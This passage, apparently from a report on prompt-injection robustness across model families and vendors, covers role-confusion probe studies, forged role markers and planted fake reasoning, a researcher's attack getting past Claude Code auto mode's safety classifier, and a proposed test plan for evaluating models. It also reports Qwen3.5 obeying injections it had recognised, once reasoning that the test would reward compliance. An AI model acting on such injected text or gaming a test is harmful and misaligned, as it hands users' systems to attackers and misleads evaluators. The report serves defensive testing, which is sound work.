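Size tiers of one generation probably share much of their post-training, so by this explanation they should also be vulnerable to similar attacks. *Role Boundary Plasticity*, a forum post by Fisher from August 2026, describes about 5,000 injection attempts on 42 models. The two gpt-oss models each failed 80 of 90 trials. But the three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 failed 94%, 83% and 34% of trials, and the largest was the most robust. Anthropic's cheapest model was the most robust of its models, while OpenAI's cheaper models were the least robust of its own. Fisher ran only six trials per model and condition, so small differences mean little, but the Nemotron gap is too large to be noise.

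A more direct test would be to pretrain two models separately and give each of two developers copies of both for post-training. Models post-trained by the same developer should fail on the same attacks if shared weaknesses come from post-training, while copies of the same pretrained model should do so if the weaknesses come from pretraining.

### Role confusion

The remaining explanation is that all current models have trouble identifying the source of text. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion. A model processes text according to the role the text sounds like, even when the text's markers assign it a different role.

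Researchers have measured role confusion with probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal representations as input. To train the probes, they put each passage of ordinary web text inside system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool markers in turn. Because the words stayed the same, a probe could learn only what the markers changed inside the model. It could then estimate, for any token, how likely the model was to be representing it as, for example, a user's message or the model's own reasoning.

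Ye and colleagues first tried the probes on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. The model's reasoning scored 85% on the reasoning probe, and 83% after they removed all the markers. When they put the whole conversation inside user markers, the reasoning still scored 85% on the reasoning probe, but only 2% on the user probe. The writing style produced the same internal signal as the markers and overrode them when the two conflicted.

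A command in Dana's mailbox is a slightly different case, because it is written like a user's message but arrives as tool output. To imitate this, Ye and colleagues took user messages from 200 real conversations and relabeled them as tool output. In four models from OpenAI, Nvidia and Alibaba, these messages scored 76% to 88% on the user probe and no more than 20% on the tool probe, so the confusion isn't specific to one model family.

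Further experiments linked the confusion to successful attacks. Ye and colleagues wrote fake reasoning in the style of each target model. When they had another model remove the characteristic phrasing but keep the argument, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Fake reasoning that justified a harmful request by the color of the user's shirt worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for a plausible justification. These attacks were jailbreaks, but they are more relevant to prompt injection than most because they depended on impersonation.

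In the most relevant test, Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a private file. They used the same command each time but placed it in 212 different templates, some of which stated that the text came from the user. They then grouped the attempts by how strongly the command registered on the user probe. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. This correlation held even after they accounted for the role each template claimed.

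Role confusion explains why fake turns and planted reasoning work on models from many developers. It also fits the general ranking of models by robustness in the competitions, if developers differ mainly in how well they have trained their models to resist familiar tricks.

The role signal doesn't explain every injection, however. While developing a defense that edits internal representations, Russinovich found that the role signal affected whether one open-weight model followed injections but had no such effect in another. Each of the five models in that study needed its own edit. Russinovich also studied attacks that keep the agent's tool call but change one of its details, such as the recipient of an email. For these attacks, the injected text's representations didn't show whether the model would comply.

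Some models also comply after correctly identifying an attack, so mistaking the attacker for the user doesn't explain every failure. In Fisher's tests, Qwen3.5 identified the injection in its reasoning in 62 of 86 trials and obeyed it in 39 of those. In at least one case, it reasoned that the test would reward compliance.

Role confusion could still make fake reasoning transfer better within a family, if successive models reason in similar styles. Ye and colleagues wrote their fake reasoning to match each target model, so they didn't test this.

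### Shared markers and templates

In Fisher's tests of Claude Opus 5, forged role markers worked even when they imitated another developer's format. A plain command in a tool result failed in all six trials. A command wrapped in generic forged markers succeeded in two of six, and one wrapped in markers copied from Meta's Llama 3 succeeded in five of six. Six trials per format are too few to rank the formats, but the results don't fit well with the idea that models depend heavily on their own role markers. If they did, forged markers should work best on the models that use them.

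The conversation format matters more for strings that software has optimized. In a separate test on Llama 2 7B, Tsai and colleagues found that GCG strings that always worked with the model's own template worked only 20% of the time with a ChatGPT-style one. Their own fingerprints, optimized on two templates, still worked every time. *SRAF* (2025), another paper on fingerprinting, also recommends optimizing strings across several templates so that they don't depend on one. A developer that changes its template may therefore break many old strings, but an attacker can prepare for this by optimizing on several templates in advance.

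Changing the format used in fine-tuning seems to matter less. When Tan and colleagues switched the format for one Llama 2 model, the success rate of their strongest jailbreak method went from 69% to 73%.

### After a new pretraining run

A new pretraining run starts from fresh weights. If related models share weaknesses because they inherit weights, attack strings fitted to the old model should mostly fail on the new one, and hidden traits that pass only between models with the same starting weights should mostly stop passing. The jailbreak strings from Llama 2 7B did fail almost completely on descendants of Llama 3.

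The fingerprinting studies also support this. Tsai and colleagues treated five models as unrelated to Llama 2, but one of them, Guanaco 7B, comes from the first generation of Llama and has the same tokenizer as Llama 2. None of the Llama 2 fingerprints worked on it. Hu and colleagues counted versions of a DeepSeek model built on an earlier Qwen among the models unrelated to Qwen3, yet false matches for Qwen3 never exceeded 1.5%. These are only a few cases, and all involve strings that software fitted closely to one model.

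The other four explanations allow a weakness to survive into a new model. Gaps in post-training should last until the developer changes the training data, and weaknesses tied to a template should last as long as the template does. A new model trained on its predecessor's outputs could acquire some of the same weaknesses, even if the two share no weights. Role confusion should persist in every new model until developers find a way to make role markers outweigh style. All four explanations mainly predict that classes of attack will keep working, although a readable string might also keep working if it doesn't depend on details of the old model's weights.

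A customer can't tell whether a release had its own pretraining run just by replaying old attacks. After a new run, gibberish strings would all stop working at once while readable tricks still succeeded, but training against injections can have the same effect, as it apparently did in Gemini 2.5.

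## What this means for attack classes and for testing a vendor's models

If Dana's employer reports the stranger's email to the model's developer and the email stops working a few weeks later, the same trick may still work when worded differently.

An attacker can write new wordings with almost no effort. If the retrained model resists 98% of new wordings, and each one succeeds or fails independently, an attacker who writes 50 has a 64% chance that at least one works. A fair test of the fix therefore needs wordings the developer has never seen, preferably by a different writer and delivered through a different tool. The tool matters because Gemini 2.5 resisted readable attacks less well in the calendar than in email, where Google had trained it.

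Models that resist nearly all attacks of one class can also be vulnerable to a closely related class. *Agent Data Injection* (Vaughan, 2026) discusses research by Choi and colleagues on coding agents. Ordinary injected commands succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against modern agents, but Choi and colleagues describe a second kind of attack, in which the planted text is disguised as trusted data instead of written as a command. In Dana's mailbox, this might be a forged line that makes the stranger's address look like her manager's. Training a model to ignore commands in its tool results doesn't help much if the text contains no command.

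### Every version and tier still in service

When a new attack works on one model, testers should try it on all the vendor's other models that customers still use. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on coding agents that check software libraries for security flaws. The attacker spreads injections through a library's source code, which lead the agent to run the attacker's program. The attack worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, its successor Sonnet 5, and the larger Opus 4.8, which is good evidence that the weakness persists across versions. It also worked on GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, so the weakness is not unique to Claude models.

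Models of different sizes in the same family can differ greatly in their vulnerability to the same fixed attack text. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a test in which a planted message poses as the user and asks the agent to complete the attacker's goal first. In 949 attempts per model, the message succeeded 17.9% of the time on DeepSeek V4 Flash, 0.9% of the time on the larger V4 Pro, and never on the newer V4.1 Flash. Someone who tested only V4 Pro or only V4.1 Flash would have missed a serious weakness in V4 Flash.

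Older versions deserve particular attention because they tend to be vulnerable to attacks that work on newer, more robust models. Customers who have upgraded can also be exposed if the new model passes some requests to an old one, as Fable 5.1 did.

### What a replay can and can't catch

Replaying earlier attacks is the easiest way to detect a regression, in which an update brings back an old weakness or makes it worse. UK AISI's *CodeIPI* (2026) is a good example of a test built for this. It has 35 coding tasks with injections and 10 without, all run in a container with no internet access. The container holds fake secrets, so software can check whether the agent touched them. The suite's version number lets testers confirm that two models faced the same attacks. It also separately counts runs in which the agent pointed out the injection.

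A suite of this size gives only a rough estimate, even for the kind of attack it contains. If none of 35 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as 8% (95% confidence limit). Repeating the same attacks narrows the estimate only for those attacks. Reflection AI's 949 attempts all used one message template, so they measure resistance to that template very precisely but provide little evidence of resistance to anything else. Reflection AI also says its zeros don't imply a zero failure rate against other attacks.

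Three of the models in that test also appear in PromptArmor's FrontierBreach, with very different attack success rates.

| Model | One fixed message (Reflection AI) | Attacks from real products (PromptArmor) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.6% | 30.5% |

The tests used different harnesses and tasks, which could explain part of the gap. But the fixed message comes from AgentDojo and has been public for years, so developers have had plenty of time to train against it.

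NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) reports a similar gap for a single model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which US government testers attacked in AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack the testers developed for the upgraded model succeeded 81% of the time. Old attacks had made the upgrade look much safer than it was, as the replay of Arena attacks later did for GPT-5.6. Allowing 25 attempts instead of one also raised the average success rate across five attack goals from 57% to 80%.

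Adaptive tests don't set a firm upper limit on risk either, because a better attacker may find more attacks that work. In the Arena, successes against every model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates but not reworded ones, so the rise doesn't show that participants kept inventing new attacks. Still, the competition ended with no sign that they were running out of attacks that worked.

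### When the developer has seen the test

Replays become less informative once the developer can train on the attacks. After the Arena, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the successful attacks on its own models and on open-weight models.

To find out whether a new Claude model inherited weaknesses, a tester would compare how well two sets of attacks transfer to it: those developed against older Claude models and those developed against equally robust models from other developers. Anthropic received the attacks on its own models, but the only attacks it received on other developers' models were those on open-weight models. If it trained the new model on the attacks it received, attacks from within the Claude family would transfer unusually badly. The within-family excess, meaning how much better those attacks transfer than attacks from other families, could then be near zero or negative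 even though the new model still shared the older models' class of weakness.

Dziemian and colleagues published 95 successful attacks on Qwen that anyone can download. They chose attacks that had failed on every closed model in the competition, which makes the set safe to publish but nearly useless for testing a closed model's successor. The full benchmark is more useful, and Gray Swan offers to run it on request.

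New attacks are the best remedy. Gray Swan held further rounds of the Arena in 2026, most recently in August, according to Reflection AI. A tester can also keep some attacks private, though withholding a dangerous one delays the fix. A reasonable compromise is to describe the attack class to the developer and send half of its wordings, then use the other half to check whether the next version resists the class.

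### Claude Code in August 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asked users to approve risky actions. Its auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that new sessions on most paid plans would start in this mode from August 14, 2026.

Anthropic hired an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test Claude Code's auto mode, and Willison (2026) quotes the result in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, without showing them to Anthropic beforehand, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. At least some of the scenarios can work, since OpenAI's Codex failed 5.83% of the time in its comparable mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and he doubted that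 any classifier could stop a project's ordinary-looking setup instructions from leading an agent to install a malicious package.

On August 26 the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes as wunderwuzzi, published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. He asked Claude Code to summarize a web page, and his own program ended up running on the computer. A series of small obstacles made each unsafe step look like the sensible way to finish the task, though the page never told Claude to run the program. As Rehberger had expected, Claude refused to open a suspicious program. It then wrote its own replacement, which ran in a folder he had prepared.

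Rehberger tested three variants five times each. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, they succeeded three, three and four times, or 10 out of 15. If the runs were comparable and independent, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) reported 6 successes in 10 trials of a separate targeted test that month.

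These results don't contradict the commissioned test, because Trajectory Labs averaged over many scenarios, while Rehberger measured how reliably one carefully built attack worked. If one scenario in a thousand contained an attack as good as his, a random set of 72 scenarios would have a 93% chance of including none. Even if the 72 tested scenarios were a random sample of some larger population, their perfect result would only show that fewer than about 4% of that population could break Claude Code. Repeating each scenario ten times hardly changes this limit. Attackers also don't choose scenarios at random, and they need only one attack that works.

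The word "unseen" can also mislead. Rehberger reports that Anthropic's Boris Cherny had said layered defenses could reduce the success rate of unseen attacks to approximately zero. The 72 scenarios were unseen in the sense that Anthropic didn't have them, but they may still have used familiar tricks. Rehberger's attack contained no obvious command for the model to reject. It is hardly a prompt injection by a strict definition, but the user still ends up with the attacker's program.

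Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. According to his paraphrase, quoted in The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the company considers it a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and doesn't guarantee security. That position is defensible, and auto mode may still be safer than asking people to approve actions. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous action, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of those actions. But a company deciding whether to give an agent access to its servers would be wrong to treat the 0% as an estimate of its risk from a determined attacker. Rehberger recommends running the agent in an isolated environment and monitoring it.

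### An attacker trained on one family

Automated attackers make adaptive testing practical, but the models an attacker was trained against can distort comparisons between vendors. Reflection AI paid Gray Swan to test Beam with Shade on 85 recorded agent sessions, with up to 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan replayed each session up to the point of the injection and let Beam continue. Reflection AI warns that the sessions may cause odd behavior in a different model, and that Shade's injection attacker was trained against Claude models, so readers should be cautious about comparing Beam's results with those of other models.

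An invented example shows what can go wrong. Two vendors have equally robust models, and testers have one attacker trained on each:

| Attacker | Success on vendor A's model | Success on vendor B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 10% | 6% |
| Trained on B | 5% | 9% |

A tester with only the first attacker would conclude that B's model is safer by four percentage points, while a tester with only the second would favor A's by the same margin. Averaged over both attackers, each model has a rate of 7.5%. Averaging works here because each attacker has the same advantage on the model it knows. Real attackers may differ in strength, and testing with an attacker trained on many vendors' models would be better still.

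Shade could bias the comparison in either direction. Practice on Claude should help Shade find weaknesses that Claude models share, which would make Beam look too safe by comparison. But Anthropic has tested several generations with Shade, and if it also trained newer models on Shade's attacks, those models would look too safe. The same uncertainty affects comparisons within the Claude family. An attacker trained on older versions has an advantage against them, so a lower attack success rate on the newest version may partly reflect the attacker's lack of practice against it.

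Few of Shade's individual injection attempts succeeded against Beam, but Reflection AI says a persistent search could still find a working attack in most scenarios. The success rate per attempt is a fair measure of how much work an attack takes, but the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds is closer to the actual risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

### When an older model's results can stand in

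Full adaptive testing of every release is expensive, and relying on the previous version's results would avoid some of that expense. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, allows something like this for the most serious risks. A developer may classify a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, and then does not need outside evaluators. To do so, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and have no known difference in design, behavior or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk.

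These conditions make sense for a risk such as help with biological weapons, where a model that knows less is usually less dangerous, but they would work badly for prompt injection. Less capable models are often easier to hijack, as the smaller GPT-5.6 models were on Gray Swan's benchmark, but sometimes the more capable model is, as with Gemini Flash-Lite. A capability score therefore can't show that a new model is at least as resistant as the old one. Nearly every new version also has different post-training, which can change how it responds to injections.

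If the old version was vulnerable to a class of attack, it is sensible to assume that the new one is too until testing shows otherwise. Even if the old version resisted the class, the new one needs a test in each setting where the company uses it, as the poor browser results for Mythos 5 showed.

Reusing results is most justified for a copy of the same model stored at lower numerical precision. Reflection AI ran its refusal tests on Beam and two such copies, which refused 88.9%, 89.7% and 88.5% of harmful requests, respectively. Those tests didn't involve injection, but they suggest that a short replay may be enough for such a copy. The copy should still run in the same harness. A short policy telling the agent to treat tool output as data cut the fixed message's success rate on gpt-oss-120b from 32.5% to 5.2%, so dropping that policy could do far more harm than changing the precision.

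### Reporting a flaw that several models share

A researcher who finds an attack on one model usually reports it to that model's developer, but other developers whose models have the same weakness may not hear about it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard reports for AI flaws, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a shared system for sending reports to everyone a flaw might affect. The AI Now Institute's attack is a clear case for such a system because it works on products from two companies.

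A good report on a flaw in one vendor's models would list each version and tier tested, the harness and safeguards in use, and the number of successes and attempts. It would also include negative results, because the vendor can't tell from a report that names only Opus 5 whether Sonnet 5 resisted the attack or wasn't tested. If the report shares the attack strings, every recipient can train on them, which makes later replays less informative. Describing the attack class with a few examples would avoid most of this problem.

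### Does a second vendor help?

Companies often buy from two suppliers so that one failure doesn't stop everything. Whether buying models from two vendors helps against prompt injection depends on how the company combines them.

Suppose a second model must approve each action, so that an attack succeeds only if it gets past both. In the earlier invented example, 50 of 1,000 attacks beat both version 1 and version 2 of one vendor's model, while 30 beat both version 1 and the rival. Using the rival instead of version 2 as the second model would cut successful attacks from 5% to 3%. That is a worthwhile improvement, but 3% is still far above the 0.8% the company might expect if it assumed the two models failed independently.

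If the company gives half its staff one model and half the other, an attacker who needs only one victim can use any attack that works on either model. That is 130 of the 1,000 attacks with versions 1 and 2, and 150 with version 1 and the rival. A second vendor makes it less likely that one attack will hijack every agent, but it gives the attacker more ways to hijack at least one.

The TRAP results for web agents suggest that the benefit of a second vendor can be even smaller. Of the 80 injections that beat GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 resisted only 8 and so would have stopped only those as a second check. OpenAI's own gpt-oss-120b would have stopped 15. Neither model was acting as a reviewer, but the result is a reason not to choose a second model just because it comes from a different vendor. The Arena's strongest attacks, which often worked across vendors, support the same conclusion.

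Giving the second model different information may matter more than choosing one from a different company. In Claude Code, Sonnet 5 is the classifier that checks Opus 5's actions, so the two could share weaknesses. However, veganmosfet notes that the classifier receives only the tool calls, which keeps injected text in the results from reaching it directly. This design has a drawback in a case like Rehberger's, where each call looked reasonable by itself and the danger lay in files the classifier didn't receive. Another vendor's classifier with the same limited input might well have approved the calls too.

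A second vendor is still useful as a replacement if a serious flaw appears and the first vendor is slow to fix it, but the company has to test the second vendor's model against the same attack before switching. Restricting what an agent can do, for example by blocking email to unknown addresses, works whichever model falls for the attack.

### A test plan for four models

Suppose a company uses the current and previous versions of one vendor's large and small models. The following plan would test all four, with two similarly robust models from other vendors for comparison. The numbers are only a starting point.

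| Stage | Tests | Models | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 50 tasks without attacks, five runs each | All six | 1,500 |
| Replay | 150 saved attacks, five runs each | All six | 4,500 |
| Adaptive attack | 40 scenarios, two attackers, 50 attempts each | The vendor's four | 16,000 |
| Cross-testing | 60 new successful attacks, five runs each | All six | 1,800 |
| Rewording | Ten attack classes, 20 new wordings each, five runs each | The vendor's four | 4,000 |

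1. **Record the setup.** Testers note the exact snapshot, harness, system message and safeguards for each model, and log which model actually answers each request. They run the tests with the company's real safeguards, and repeat a sample without them to see how much depends on the model. Opus 5's perfect result in 129 browser scenarios, for example, held only with auto mode on, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.
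2. **Check ordinary work.** A model that can't finish the tasks may resist attacks only because it gets stuck.
3. **Replay the archive.** About 50 of the 150 attacks should be ones that failed on their original target, so that testers can estimate chance overlap and notice new weaknesses. Five runs will reveal an attack that works half the time with 97% probability, but one that works a tenth of the time with only 41%. A clear increase on a new model is a reason to delay the upgrade.
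4. **Attack each model afresh.** One attacker should have practiced on this vendor's models and the other on different vendors' models. Each gets the same number of attempts on each model, without knowing its name. Software checks whether the harmful action took place. If nobody breaks any of the 40 scenarios, up to about 7% of similar scenarios could still be breakable by attackers of this strength and persistence.
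5. **Move the successes around.** Testers take up to 15 new successful attacks from each of the four models and run them unchanged on all six. Reruns on the original model set the ceiling for transfer. The two outside models show how much of the overlap is specific to the vendor.
6. **Reword them.** Someone who didn't write the original attacks writes 20 new versions for each class and tries them on all four models. If a class beats any one of them, the company treats all four as exposed until these results are in, and limits the agents' permissions in the meantime.
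7. **Report half.** The vendor receives a description of each class, the results for every model and half of the wordings. The company keeps the rest for the next release.

The adaptive stage accounts for more than half of the 27,800 runs. A company that can't afford to run it on all four models should start with the most robust one, because attacks that succeed against it are the most likely to work on the others. Few attempts will succeed, perhaps one in 200 for a model like Opus 4.5. Testing that model alone will also miss weaknesses that only the smaller or older models have, so the next part of the budget should go to those, starting with whichever one processes the most untrusted text.

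The company should repeat the replay whenever the vendor changes a model, even if the name stays the same, and whenever its own staff change the harness or a safeguard. It should also run another adaptive round for each new version or new kind of tool.
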